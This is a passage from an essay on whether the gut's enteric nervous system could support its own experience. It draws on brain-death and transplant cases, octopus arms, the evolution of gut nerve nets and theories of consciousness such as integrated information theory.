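Anaesthesia is the reverse case, because the gut keeps working while the person's experience has stopped. Bayliss and Starling discovered the law of the intestine in anaesthetised dogs, and Buchanan and colleagues recorded responses to sugar in the vagus nerves of anaesthetised mice. Li and colleagues note that in people, inhaled anaesthetics and opioids disrupt the gut but don't silence it completely. So enteric neurons can be active, and signals can even travel up the vagus, while the patient feels nothing.

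In brain death, the whole brain, including the brainstem, has permanently stopped working, though a ventilator can keep the heart beating for a time. For *The effect of brain death and coma on gastric myoelectrical activity* (2016), Bor, Bordin and colleagues placed electrodes on the abdomens of 15 brain-dead patients and nine patients in deep comas, then gave them liquid food through a tube. The stomach's rhythm averaged about three cycles a minute in both groups, which is normal, but it was often irregular. In 11 of the 15 brain-dead patients, the signal became stronger after the feed, as it does in healthy people. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups, although with so few patients they could have missed one.

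Pacemaker cells produce the stomach's rhythm, so these recordings don't show that the patients' enteric neurons were firing. Transplantation provides better evidence that the neurons survive, because donated bowels usually come from brain-dead people, and they go on to work in the recipients.

Doctors treat a brain-dead person's consciousness as gone, regardless of gut activity. If they are right, gut activity cannot sustain any part of the person's experience without a working brain. This is consistent with Hasler's constitutive claim, because he says only that the gut makes up part of experience, and that part may depend on the brain.

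Hasler also suggests, when discussing psychedelics, that the partial-subject thesis would gain support if the gut's response to a drug persisted while the brain's was abolished. But other parts of the nervous system also keep working without the brain. *Abnormal movements in critical care patients with brain injury* describes spinal reflexes in brain-dead patients, including the rare "Lazarus sign", in which the arms bend quickly and then return to the patient's sides. Few people think these reflexes show that the spinal cord feels anything, so a persistent gut response would need some further feature to count as evidence of feeling.

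### Cause or component?

These cases rule out the strongest version of the constitutive reading, that nobody could have ordinary experience without normal gut activity. Hasler makes the weaker claim that the gut makes up a substantial part of experience. The losses patients describe, such as no longer feeling hungry after a vagotomy, fit that claim, but they fit equally well with the causal reading, that the gut influences experience without being part of it.

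Mismatches between gut activity and feeling are more informative, and they occur in both directions. A transplanted bowel can coordinate its contractions without any nerve through which the recipient could feel them, and a patient can feel movement in a rectum that has been removed. Someone who holds the constitutive reading can answer that gut activity is part of experience only while the gut is connected to the brain, and that something else can take its place when it is missing. But with those additions, the constitutive reading makes the same predictions about these patients as the causal reading, which is simpler.

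A defender can also reply that the patients have lost less than it seems. Someone with a spinal injury still has a vagus nerve, someone without a vagus still has spinal nerves, and both still receive signals from hormones and the face. *Bodily maps of emotions and pain* notes that people with pure autonomic failure still have emotions, but that disease mainly damages the nerves that carry commands to the organs, and many of the sensory nerves survive. So these cases can't show that emotion can occur without signals from the body.

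After decades of meals, the brain of an adult who loses the vagus may also have learned to produce a feeling of fullness without the usual signal. If so, the gut could be essential for developing certain feelings even if adults can have them without it. The best test would be a person who had received almost no gut signals since birth, but such a person would be very hard to find because even babies with severe bowel disease usually keep the nerves connecting the gut to the brain.

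This second reply supports the causal reading more than the constitutive one. If the brain can produce fullness from memory and a few substitute signals, then stomach activity is not a necessary part of feeling full. Gautron reports that hunger and fullness change in quality after a stomach bypass, which a defender of the constitutive reading could take as a sign that the substitute feels different. But the operation also changes gut hormones and how fast food reaches the intestine, so the causal reading would predict a change too. Overall, the evidence from these patients favors the view that gut activity causes some feelings over the view that it is part of experience itself, though it doesn't prove it.

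### Why patients cannot report a second subject

None of these cases counts against the partial-subject thesis. The brain controls speech, so a gut with its own experience could not report it through the patient. Split-brain patients are easier to study because, after surgery disconnects their hemispheres, each hemisphere can still answer questions by moving a hand.

If the bowel has experiences of its own, and they depend only on its own network, then a surgeon who transplants a bowel may be moving a simple subject of experience from a dead person into a living one. Most people will find this hard to believe, but that is a reason to doubt the thesis only if they already have grounds for thinking the bowel feels nothing.

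Hasler proposes to look for markers of sentience instead of reports. He would test whether sensitisation, conditioning and flexible responses survive in guts that have lost their outside nerves, including those of people with high spinal injuries or vagotomies. He would take the loss of these markers as strong evidence that the gut's apparent sophistication depends on the brain, but he accepts that their survival would not establish a second subject of experience. Patient studies so far have mostly measured movement, emptying and appetite, so they don't show whether the markers survive.

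A negative result would also be harder to interpret than Hasler allows. *The enteric nervous system and the musculature of the colon are altered* reports changes in the colon's nerves and muscle in people with spinal cord injury or spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine. If conditioning failed in such a colon, the cause might be damaged tissue rather than the lost connection to the brain. Researchers would have to test the bowel soon after the injury, or show that its neurons were still healthy.

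## Gut nerves across the animal kingdom

Comparing species can show how old gut neurons are and what they do in animals without a brain, although no animal can report a second subject of experience in its gut. Some researchers conclude that the enteric nervous system (ENS) was the first brain, which makes it sound like a good candidate for experience. There is good evidence that nerve nets serving digestion are very old, but it is uncertain whether the vertebrate ENS descends from them, and hardly anyone has argued that those early nets felt anything. People often mix up these three claims.

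### A gut with tentacles

*Hydra* is a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish. Its body is a tube two cell layers thick, with a ring of tentacles around the mouth, so it is little more than a gut that can catch food. *A new look at the architecture and dynamics* puts its neurons at 500 to 2,000, depending on the animal's size. They form a loose net with no brain. Hanson (2023) explains in *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* that some of the sensory neurons face the surrounding water and others face the digestive cavity.

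When *Hydra* stings a water flea, a chemical called glutathione leaks from the wound. The tentacles then bend towards the mouth, and the mouth opens. In 2004 Hiroshi Shimizu and colleagues described three later movements that depend on the nerve net and resemble swallowing, segmentation and defecation in mammals. These movements are probably the best reason to compare *Hydra*'s nerve net with the one in the human gut.

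*Hydra* can live without neurons. Researchers use drugs to kill the stem cells that produce them, and over several weeks the animal loses the neurons it already has. According to Hanson, it still grows, buds and regenerates a lost head, as long as somebody feeds it by hand. The same stem cells also make the stinging cells that catch prey, so the missing neurons may not be the only reason the animal can't feed itself. Its need for hand-feeding therefore doesn't show that the nerve net is mainly for feeding.

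*Hydra*'s nerve net controls movement as well as digestion. *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026) reports that several groups of neurons work together to control feeding, contraction and the somersaults *Hydra* uses to move around. Its movement towards light depends on whether it has eaten, according to *Phototaxis is a satiety-dependent behavioral sequence in Hydra vulgaris*. *Hydra* is mostly gut and the net is its whole nervous system, so the net resembles an early brain about as much as an early ENS.

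An animal doesn't need a brain to have something like hunger. In *Satiety differentially modulates feeding steps in the jellyfish Cladonema*, jellyfish that had eaten were slower at every step of catching and swallowing prey. A signal of fullness spread through the body, and the tentacles then inhibited the feeding steps they control. The jellyfish may have felt full, but a chemical that damped down the tentacles without causing any feeling would have the same effect.

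### The worm's throat

The roundworm *C. elegans*, about a millimetre long, has a digestive nervous system that is even more separate from the rest of its nervous system than the human one is. Of the worm's 302 neurons, 20 lie in the pharynx, a muscular throat that sucks in bacteria and grinds them up. The only direct wiring between those 20 and the other 282 runs through one pair of neurons, though chemical signals also pass between the two groups.

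In 1989 Leon Avery and Robert Horvitz used a laser to kill all 20 neurons in the throat of the worm *C. elegans*. The throat went on pumping, because its muscle can generate a rhythm by itself. But without one of those neurons, M4, food doesn't pass through the throat properly and the worm starves.

The worm's intestine has no neurons of its own. Its cells produce a rhythm that repeats about every 45 seconds, and neurons outside the intestine make the worm expel waste. So an animal can digest food without a nerve net along its gut.

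Few people would believe that the worm's throat, with about 20 neurons that mostly adjust a pump, is a second subject of experience. Yet those neurons are more isolated from the rest of the nervous system than the human gut's neurons are, so people must think that isolation alone doesn't make a second subject likely.

### The "first brain"

Furness and Stebbing give the fullest argument that the ENS evolved before the central nervous system (CNS) in *The first brain* (2018). They write that every animal investigated has an ENS, including some they regard as having no CNS, such as *Hydra* and the echinoderms (starfish, sea cucumbers and their relatives). The ENS has a similar general form in *Hydra*, sea cucumbers, octopuses and humans, and its neurons use similar chemicals. They infer that the ENS arose once, before the ancestors of jellyfish split from those of insects and vertebrates, and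 that the CNS appeared only after that split.

Nick Spencer's group at Flinders University makes a similar argument, which it restated in *The Journal of Physiology* in October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Australian researchers suggest gut's nervous system evolved before brain* (2026), the group proposes that the nervous system may have begun in the gut to help early organisms obtain energy, and that the brain evolved later to support it.

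These early nets should not be called brains. *Minding the gut* points out that the ENS has little centralisation, so "first brain" should mean only "first nervous system". This applies more strongly to *Hydra*, whose net has no centre that collects signals from the rest of the body and sends out commands.

It is also unclear whether nervous systems arose to serve digestion. Hanson describes the traditional view that they arose to coordinate and move many-celled bodies, and *Elementary nervous systems* discusses a hypothesis that links the first nerve nets to networks of contracting tissue. *Hydra* can't settle this, because its neurons control both eating and moving. It is also a distant relative, not our ancestor, so its nerve net has had as long to change as our brains have. *A single neuron subset governs a single coactive neuron circuit* notes that comb jellies, which look like jellyfish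 but belong to a different group, might have evolved their nervous systems separately, in which case there was more than one origin to explain.

*Five Breakthroughs* dates the first nervous systems to around 600 million years ago and describes them as diffuse nets, with brains emerging later. Some of those nets very probably handled food, among other things.

### Where vertebrate gut neurons come from

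Most or all of the first neurons in a vertebrate's gut come from the neural crest, which forms along the edges of the sheet of cells that folds up to become the brain and spinal cord. Some neural crest cells then migrate into the gut. Only vertebrates have a true neural crest. *Development, Diversity, and Neurogenic Capacity of Enteric Glia* notes that the gut neurons of insects have a different origin. These neurons lie mostly in the front part of the gut, while the hindgut gets its nerves from the central nervous system.

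One explanation is that the ancestors of vertebrates kept the old gut net but changed which embryonic cells supplied it. Such changes do happen. In 2017 Stephen Green, Marianne Bronner and a colleague reported that lampreys, which are jawless fish, lack the group of crest cells that supplies most of the ENS in mice and humans, and that their gut neurons come from crest cells further down the body. If Kulkarni and colleagues are right about mice, the source can also change within one animal's lifetime. The neural crest therefore complicates the argument for descent without refuting it.

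The other explanation is that the old net dwindled or disappeared, and vertebrates evolved a new one using the same genes. The chemical similarities that Furness and Stebbing rely on would fit this explanation too. The jellyfish group has an almost complete set of the genes that more advanced nervous systems use, so two gut nets that evolved separately would share much of their chemistry. The evidence for a common origin would be stronger if the gut neurons of many species shared a combination of active genes that other neurons in the same animals lacked.

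If vertebrates evolved a new nerve net, the human ENS is younger than the brain, because the ancestors of vertebrates already had at least a simple brain. The label "first brain" would then be wrong for the human gut, even if it were right for *Hydra*.

Hasler accepts that old gut nerves don't imply old experience, but he writes that the age of the ENS and the way it assembles itself in the embryo are "consistent with its being a locus of primary rather than derived experience". Both facts are equally consistent with the ENS never having felt anything. Immune defences are much older than neurons, and nobody infers from their age that they feel.

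The Flinders researchers don't claim that the early nerve nets had experiences. In *How the first brain (the brain in the gut) controls gut movements*, a post about their 2021 experiments, they write that *Hydra* makes its complex movements "without conscious thought". Like Gershon's remark, this doesn't rule out feeling, but they offer no evidence of it.

### The Cambrian accounts

The scientists and philosophers who have studied the origin of experience in most detail place it around the Cambrian, which began about 539 million years ago. Animals with eyes, legs or fins, and central brains became common then, and many hunted each other.

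Researchers disagree about what mattered for the origin of experience. In *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt emphasise brains that process signals in several stages and use distance senses, such as sight and smell, to build detailed maps of the world. Ginsburg and Jablonka look for open-ended learning. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects have experiences because their brains, like the vertebrate midbrain, combine information about the moving body and its surroundings into a single model. They doubt that *C. elegans* has such a model. A hungry worm moves around more, but unlike an ant or a bee, it shows no sign of returning to a place where it once found food.

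In *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, a talk at New York University, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) argued that evolution gives animals a point of view by building sensing, action and the processing that links them. He also thinks that experience depends on large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as brain waves, as well as the signals that pass between neurons.

| Account | What experience is tied to | The human gut |
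|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Mallatt | Distance senses, and maps built up in several stages | Senses only what touches or stretches it, or reaches it in the blood; no known maps of this kind |
| Ginsburg and Jablonka | Open-ended associative learning | No evidence of it |
| Barron and Klein | One model of a moving body in its surroundings | Doesn't move through space, and has no known model of it |
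| Godfrey-Smith | Sensing and action that form a point of view, and large-scale electrical patterns | Senses and acts, and has a large-scale rhythm in the colon |

The gut does best on Godfrey-Smith's account, since it senses and acts, and the mouse colon has a long-range rhythm. But the brain waves that interest him can also reflect what an animal is attending to, as well as keeping neurons synchronized. He describes an experiment in which flies saw two objects flickering at different rates. A faster rhythm in the fly's brain synchronized with the flicker of the object the fly was attending to, usually the larger one. When the researchers switched on a reward circuit to make the smaller object more attractive, the rhythm became linked to that object's flicker instead. Nobody has shown that the colon's rhythm follows one stimulus over another in this way, let alone that the animal's needs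 affect which one it follows.

Hasler says that Godfrey-Smith allows a minimal case of experience for the box jellyfish, a fast swimmer with two dozen eyes, but places most of its relatives at or below the threshold for experience. The case rests on how the box jellyfish senses and moves, not on how it digests food.

Hasler replies that a conscious system doesn't have to move about. He is right that consciousness can't require movement at every moment, since a completely paralysed person may be fully conscious. But that person's brain still represents a body in a world, which the gut has never had to do. A better reply is that a trait can last beyond its first use or gain new ones. Feathers probably evolved before flight, and experience might have arisen for hunting and later appeared in organs that don't hunt. Barron and Klein also offer only a sufficient condition for experience, so the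 gut's failure to meet it doesn't prove that the gut has no experience.

Still, anyone who makes this reply needs to explain what experience would do for the gut, or why it would be there if it did nothing. Hasler concedes that the Cambrian accounts are the strongest evolutionary objection to the partial-subject thesis and that no worked-out account places the origin of experience earlier. The Cambrian accounts don't count against the contributory thesis on its causal reading. An animal that hunts needs to know when it is hungry, so signals from the gut would be useful to a brain that already produces experience.

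### What an octopus arm can do

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly two-thirds of them in its arms. Each arm has around 40 million, about a quarter of Michel and colleagues' total for the human gut. Hasler calls octopuses "gut-brained" in many respects because so much of their nervous system lies outside the head.

An octopus's arm can do a lot without the brain. In experiments C. H. F. Rowell published in 1963, a severed arm grasped with its suckers when he touched them. When he pricked the arm, its skin flinched and it moved away from the pin. In 2001 Germán Sumbre and colleagues cut the connections between octopuses' arms and brains and then stimulated the arms, which extended almost as they do when an intact octopus reaches for something.

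In 2014 Nir Nesher and colleagues found that the suckers of severed octopus arms would not grip octopus skin, although they readily gripped an arm that had been skinned. Something in the skin, probably a chemical, seems to stop them. Hasler counts the gut's ability to tell self from non-self in its favour, but a severed arm does something similar, possibly through a very simple reflex.

### Are the arms separate subjects?

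The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has made the fullest case that each octopus arm is its own cognitive system. The arms store programs for standard movements, such as bringing food to the mouth, and run them with only sparse connections to the brain. Godfrey-Smith has written that we should at least consider that an octopus may have multiple selves, though he favours the view that the arms separate from the whole only in some situations.

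Joe Gottlieb assessed whether octopus arms have minds of their own in work for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which wanted to know whether one octopus should count as several animals when people decide how to help them. He assumes that each animal is one subject unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn this. He finds some evidence that the arms have minds in a very undemanding sense, but none that they have experiences. For example, he finds no evidence that an arm can learn to link two events separated by a gap in time, or quickly unlearn a rule when it is reversed.

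Rowell's pinprick looks like better evidence, but Gottlieb points out that the legs of people with complete spinal cord injuries also pull away from things the person can't feel. He also discusses a 2021 study in which Robyn Crook injected acid into the arms of pygmy octopuses. The animals groomed the spot until she numbed it, and they came to prefer a chamber where they had received the anaesthetic. This is good evidence that octopuses feel pain, but Crook concluded that the brain processes the painful signals. Gottlieb therefore suggests that the octopus may feel pain in its arm without the arm itself feeling it.

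He gives a credence, or degree of belief, of no more than 0.025 to the hypothesis that an octopus normally contains up to nine subjects, one for the brain and one for each arm. His figure for rare situations such as amputation is 0.035. These numbers are one philosopher's judgement, and someone who didn't take a single subject as the starting point would probably give higher ones. They also apply only to subjects whose experiences feel good or bad, so an arm with only neutral experiences wouldn't count.

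### How an arm differs from a gut

The human intestine is in one way a stronger candidate than the octopus arm for having its own experience, because it is largely independent of the brain even when the nerves connecting them are intact. Carls-Diamante's case for experience in the arm is strongest when the arm is severed, and Gottlieb objects that octopuses rarely lose their arms before they die. In ordinary life the brain often directs the arms. In 2011 Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that octopuses could learn to guide one arm through a maze to food that they could see but the arm could not taste.

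In most other ways the arm is the better candidate. It reaches, explores objects and pulls away from harm, whereas the gut can only squeeze, relax, secrete or absorb. The arm also has a central nerve cord that could combine signals from many suckers, while the gut's neurons form a net with no obvious place for this to happen. If we give only a few per cent credence to experience in the arm, despite its wider range of behaviour, it is hard to see why we should give more to experience in the gut.

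An octopus also has an enteric nervous system, according to Furness and Stebbing. But in the debate over whether an octopus is one subject or nine, the nine possible subjects are the brain and the eight arms, and the gut is not counted.

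## What theories of consciousness say about the gut

When people consider what might be conscious, in humans or in octopuses, they overlook the gut mostly out of habit. A theory of consciousness should provide a better basis for including or excluding it, namely a criterion, such as a kind of wiring or a kind of task, that the enteric nervous system (ENS) either meets or doesn't. But researchers designed most of these theories to explain differences within the human brain, such as why a person notices one picture and misses another. It is often unclear how to apply them to an organ that can't report anything, so several of the conclusions depend on how loosely one reads the criterion.

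### Integrated information theory

Of the main theories, integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, is the most favourable to the idea that the gut could support experience. Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has, such as unity and definite borders, and infers that the physical system behind an experience must have them too. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) states these requirements mathematically.

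To measure how unified a set of neurons is, they ask how strongly its present state determines its next state. Then they cut the set into parts by replacing the signals between the parts with random noise, and ask again. The loss from a given cut is:

loss = *p*<sub>whole</sub> × log₂(*p*<sub>whole</sub> / *p*<sub>cut</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>whole</sub> is the probability of the next state when the set is intact, and *p*<sub>cut</sub> is the probability of the same state after the cut. Suppose two switches each copy the other. Their present state fixes their next state, so *p*<sub>whole</sub> is 1. If the cut replaces both connections with noise, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so *p*<sub>cut</sub> is 1/4 and the loss is 2. If the switches ignored each other, the cut would change nothing, so the loss would be 0.

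The full calculation does the same for the set's past state and keeps the smaller of the two losses. It also compares every possible cut and uses the one that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could break. The result is the set's integrated information, written φ. A set made of two halves that barely affect each other scores close to zero, however active each half is. So does a set in which one part sends signals but never receives any. The vagus nerve carries signals in both directions, so the brain and gut together should score above zero.

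### The exclusion rule

Many overlapping sets of neurons will have a positive score, including the brain, most of the brain, and the brain plus the gut. The exclusion rule prevents them all from being conscious at once. Albantakis and colleagues apply it in rounds:

1. Find the set with the highest score. It is conscious, and they call it a complex.
2. Remove its neurons from the search.
3. Look for the highest-scoring set among the neurons that are left, and repeat until none remain.

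Suppose the brain alone scores 50 and the gut alone scores 10. These numbers are illustrative, and for now the only other candidate is the two organs together.

| Score of brain and gut together | First complex | What is left | Is the gut a separate conscious system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Brain (50) | Gut (10) | Yes |
| 20 | Brain (50) | Gut (10) | Yes |
| 60 | Brain and gut together (60) | Nothing | No |

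If the joint score is 60, the person's experience belongs to the brain and gut together, as in the constitutive reading of the contributory thesis. Neither organ then has an experience of its own. In *Where Is Consciousness?*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes the same consequence for crowds, where a group mind could exist only if each member lost their own consciousness.

The joint score of 20 is easy to misinterpret. Short summaries of IIT often give a simpler rule, that a system is conscious only if it outscores every system it overlaps. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) gives this version. The gut fails by that rule because it scores 10 and the joint system scores 20, but the joint system also fails because the brain scores 50. The gut as a whole would then belong to no conscious system, although the paper also states that all matter belongs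 to exactly one.

The procedure in rounds avoids this problem. Once the brain is identified as a complex, its neurons are removed from the search. This rules out the joint system, which contains those neurons, and leaves no overlapping system that outscores the gut. Albantakis and colleagues state that outscoring every overlapping system is sufficient for being a complex, so a system can fail that test and still be one. Similarly, in one of their simulated networks, all six units together score 0.15, but four of them score 0.27 on their own. Those four become the first complex, and the other two form a second.

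This makes IIT more favourable to gut consciousness than Hasler realises. He asks whether the gut or the joint system has the higher score, and suggests it might be the gut because the vagus nerve is narrow. But when systems are selected in rounds, the gut doesn't have to outscore the joint system, as long as the brain does.

### One gut subject or thousands

A real search would have far more than three candidates. Albantakis and colleagues suspect that the main complex in a human brain is towards the back of the cortex, and that the other regions form many smaller complexes. If so, gut neurons might form a complex with some leftover neurons from the brainstem or spinal cord.

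The gut would also have to outscore its own parts. If one stretch of colon scored 12 and the whole gut scored 10, the stretch of colon would be a complex and would rule out the whole gut as one. Another of the simulated networks has three tightly linked pairs of units with weak links between the pairs, and it splits into three complexes. Albantakis and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum doesn't contribute to consciousness because its wiring is modular in this way. *System Integrated Information* also reports that such weak links lower a system's score. If the gut's circuits are mostly short and local, IIT implies thousands of tiny subjects in the gut. For the gut to be the single subject that Hasler has in mind, its long-range connections would have to be strong enough to make the whole organ one complex.

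A complex may still have little experience. A second quantity, Φ, measures how much experience a complex has by adding up the integrated information of all the causal relations inside it. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a Φ of about 8, while six units with varied, overlapping connections have a Φ of about 11,000. The gut has both chains of interneurons and a dense net, so we can't tell which of the two examples it resembles more.

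IIT can also be used to guess what the experience would be like. Barrett and colleagues describe work linking grids of neurons to the experience of space, and one-way chains to the feeling that time flows. By that reasoning, the net of neurons around the gut might have a dim sense of space or of time flowing. This gives no reason to expect the comfort or discomfort that Hasler attributes to the gut, and Barrett and colleagues doubt that IIT can capture the capacity for suffering at all.

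### What else would be conscious

The gut is one of many candidates for consciousness under integrated information theory (IIT). Christof Koch, in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, accepts that his liver may have some experience, though probably not very much, and thinks a bacterium likely feels something. *Awareness and integrated information theory identify plant meristems* uses IIT to argue that the growing tips of plants are conscious. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of idle logic gates would have a higher Φ, IIT's measure of consciousness, than any person.

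Barrett and colleagues don't think this refutes the theory. They reply that an idle grid's experience would never change and would contain only empty space, and that every theory of consciousness has some implausible consequence. They suggest reserving "consciousness" for complexes with rich enough contents and calling the rest "proto-consciousness". That is sensible, but the question about the gut then becomes how much Φ it has.

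Nobody can answer that question. According to Barrett and colleagues, researchers have never computed Φ for any real physical system, and the mathematics doesn't define it for a brain. The formulas assume that a system's next state depends only on its present state. If a model records only which neurons are firing, this is false of brains, because their earlier activity matters too. It is also false of the gut, where a sensory neuron can stay more excitable for hours after a burst of input.

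Hasler proposes using approximate measures instead. Barrett and colleagues object to the word "approximate", because nobody can say how far these measures are from a quantity that has no defined value. Different measures have also moved in opposite directions when researchers applied them to the same simple models. In the most successful one, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how varied the electrical response is. The response is varied in people who are awake, and simple and local in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Researchers could try a similar pulse on an isolated colon, but the result would be harder to interpret because a colon can't report whether it was conscious, and they trust the measure partly because people can.

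### Blackmon's objection to exclusion

Blackmon (2021), in *Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems*, argues that the exclusion rule makes consciousness depend on irrelevant facts about a system's surroundings. Whether a system has the highest score depends on the systems that overlap with it, just as whether someone is the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there.

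Suppose the brain and gut together score 60, so the gut has no experience of its own. Surgeons then remove the gut and keep it alive, and a simple machine sends its cut nerves exactly the signals that the brain would have sent. Every enteric neuron behaves as it would have in the body, but because the joint system no longer exists, the gut becomes a complex and starts to feel something. Two physically identical guts receiving identical signals would therefore differ in whether they were conscious.

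Tononi defends exclusion partly on grounds of simplicity, since it limits the number of conscious beings. Blackmon replies that it also complicates the theory, because it treats some things as conscious and others as unconscious even when they are physically identical. In a different defence, Barrett and colleagues suggest that "intrinsic" in IIT means only that experience doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view, so outside matter can still affect it. That removes the contradiction, but I doubt many people will find the two guts less odd.

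Blackmon would drop IIT's rule against overlapping conscious systems. The brain, the gut and the two together could then all be conscious, regardless of the combined system's score. This change, the best-known repair to IIT, would strengthen the case for a conscious gut, but only by allowing a great many other conscious subjects, which raises the problem of how one could exist inside another.

### Global workspace theory

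Global workspace theory starts from the fact that the brain does most of its work unconsciously and in parallel. Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and others later developed a neural version. In this theory, many specialised processes compete for a workspace with very limited capacity. When content gains access, neural activity rises suddenly and then sustains itself, which Dehaene calls ignition. The workspace then broadcasts the content to other systems, such as memory, speech and planning, and this broadcast makes the content conscious.

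In a typical experiment, researchers flash a word and then cover it with a pattern. If the flash is too short, activity in the visual areas fades, but if it lasts a few hundredths of a second longer, people see the word, and about a third of a second later activity spreads across much of the cortex. This resembles the slow brain wave that followed the vibrations of a swallowed capsule only when people felt them. On this theory, a gut signal would become part of experience by entering the brain's workspace, which fits the causal reading of the contributory thesis well.

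Hasler calls global workspace theory the weakest fit for the gut's own network among the theories he considers. He points out that digestion combines information about nutrients, acidity, stretch and microbes over several hours, and uses it to coordinate several organs. But he compares this to a clearing house, where streams of information meet and are reconciled. This doesn't require a limited space, a single winner or a broadcast to systems that couldn't otherwise get the information.

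He does suggest looking for ignition in the giant contraction that sweeps backwards up the small intestine before vomiting and stops whatever the gut was doing. However, this is a bad example of independent gut activity, because the brainstem triggers it through the vagus. The colonic motor complex would be a better example, since an isolated colon produces it. But an all-or-none response isn't enough to show ignition, because a flushing toilet has one too. Researchers would have to give the colon two stimuli that call for opposite responses, then show that it responds to only one, that the resulting signal outlasts the stimulus, and that the signal reaches neurons controlling secretion and blood flow as well as muscle.

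The theory's main weakness here is that it may explain only access consciousness, since its evidence comes mostly from people reporting what they saw. Someone who thinks experience can occur without access will not accept what the theory implies about the gut as final.

### Recurrent processing and higher-order theories

Victor Lamme, a Dutch neuroscientist, thinks that experience needs much less than a global broadcast. When an image reaches the eye, signals travel up through the visual areas in about a tenth of a second. Lamme argues that this process is unconscious and that experience begins when the higher areas send signals back to the lower ones, which he calls recurrent processing.

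The ENS has loops, since its intrinsic sensory neurons excite one another. If any loop of neurons were enough for consciousness, the gut would qualify, but so would the spinal cord. Lamme's evidence for recurrent processing theory concerns a narrower kind of loop, which helps the visual system organise a scene, for example by separating an object from its background. Nobody has found anything like that in the gut. The theory doesn't specify how much recurrence, or what kind, would be enough outside the cortex, which is a weakness.

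Higher-order theories set a much stricter test. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. The gut would therefore have to represent itself as sensing stretch, in addition to having neurons that respond to it. An enteric motor neuron may sense the contraction it has just caused, but that is information about the muscle, and there is no evidence that the gut represents its own sensing.

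Higher-order theories imply that the gut is not conscious, but they might also exclude many animals. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Jonathan Birch (2024) notes that some higher-order theorists tie consciousness to a particular kind of prefrontal cortex, and so doubt that even some other mammals are conscious. Anyone confident that a rat or a newborn baby can feel pain has a reason to distrust such a demanding theory when it implies that something is not conscious.

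### Predictive processing

According to predictive processing accounts, the brain constantly predicts its inputs and corrects itself when they differ from its predictions. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argues that emotions arise when the brain predicts and controls the state of the body. The gut also has to cope with things it can't control, such as what a person eats, so Hasler thinks these accounts fit it well. He concedes that this fit proves very little, because one can also describe a thermostat as reducing the difference between an expected and an actual temperature.

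Hasler lists three features that would separate real inference from a reflex. The system should anticipate events, revise its model when predictions fail, and give more weight to reliable signals than to noisy ones. The third works like this:

new estimate = prediction + *w* × (signal − prediction)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and is higher for a more reliable signal. If a circuit predicts a stretch of 10 and its sensors measure 20, its new estimate is 18 when the sensors are reliable and *w* is 0.8, but 12 when they are noisy and *w* is 0.2. An ordinary thermostat gives every reading the same weight.

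Researchers could test for this in the gut by randomly varying the stretch of an isolated segment for a while, then applying a standard stretch. A weaker response than after a steady period would suggest that the gut had lowered *w*, provided that the sensors hadn't adapted. Hasler admits that scientists have so far assumed, more than demonstrated, that the gut has all three features.

Even a clear success would not show that the gut feels anything. Birch points out that when a person holds a cup, the brain continually makes tiny adjustments to the grip that the person doesn't feel. If the brain can do such delicate work unconsciously, the gut might too.

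### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka's criterion for consciousness is open-ended associative learning, which they call unlimited associative learning. The gut has not clearly shown even simple conditioning, so it is far from meeting this criterion. But they treat such learning only as a sign of consciousness, and its absence is weaker evidence against consciousness than its presence is for it, because a system might have experiences and still learn very little.

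### Feeling as the regulation of the body

The South African neuropsychologist Mark Solms gives the body a larger role in consciousness than most theorists do. He thinks the most basic form of consciousness is feeling, through which an animal learns how well it is meeting its needs. A hungry, tired animal can't eat and sleep at the same time, so it has to decide which need is more urgent. But Solms places the source of feeling in the upper brainstem, not the gut. Children born with almost no cortex can still laugh and cry, while damage to a small part of the upper brainstem can put an adult in a coma.

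On this view, the gut supplies the need, and the feeling arises when the brainstem registers it. That supports the causal reading of the contributory thesis, but not the claim that there is a subject in the gut. Even separated from the brainstem, Solms's idea doesn't imply that every system that regulates itself has feelings, because he doesn't think all regulation is felt. The body adjusts its blood pressure all day without the person noticing, and a need becomes a feeling when automatic control isn't enough and the animal has to do something. Peristalsis looks much more like blood pressure control than like a felt need. When the gut can't cope, it is the person who feels sick and stops eating.

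The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives the body a larger role. He agrees that feelings concern the regulation of life and that the brainstem is essential to them. In 2013 he and his colleagues described a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain but still felt pain, hunger and emotion. Damasio has also argued that feelings depend on a continuous loop between brain and body, because chemicals in the blood reach some neurons directly and the brain changes the state of the organs even as it senses them.

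Damasio's account comes closer to the constitutive reading. If the loop between body and brain is the feeling, then the gut's part of the loop belongs to the person's experience. If the loop only shapes what the brain does, the causal reading is enough. Either way, the account needs a brain to complete the loop, so an isolated colon would feel nothing. Hasler makes a similar point about embodied theories of mind, on which the person thinks with the gut although the gut itself doesn't think.

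A difficulty for both accounts is that a structure can be necessary for feeling without producing it. The upper brainstem, for example, may keep the rest of the brain awake while other regions produce feelings. The children without a cortex are evidence against that explanation, but only if their laughter and crying express feelings.

### Birch's markers of sentience

Because the theories disagree so much, Birch prefers to look for markers of sentience that don't depend on any one of them. By sentience he means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Hasler applies this approach to the ENS and concludes that it has enough markers to be a credible candidate for sentience. The fairest way to check this conclusion is to see which markers researchers have found in gut tissue with no connection to the brain or spinal cord.

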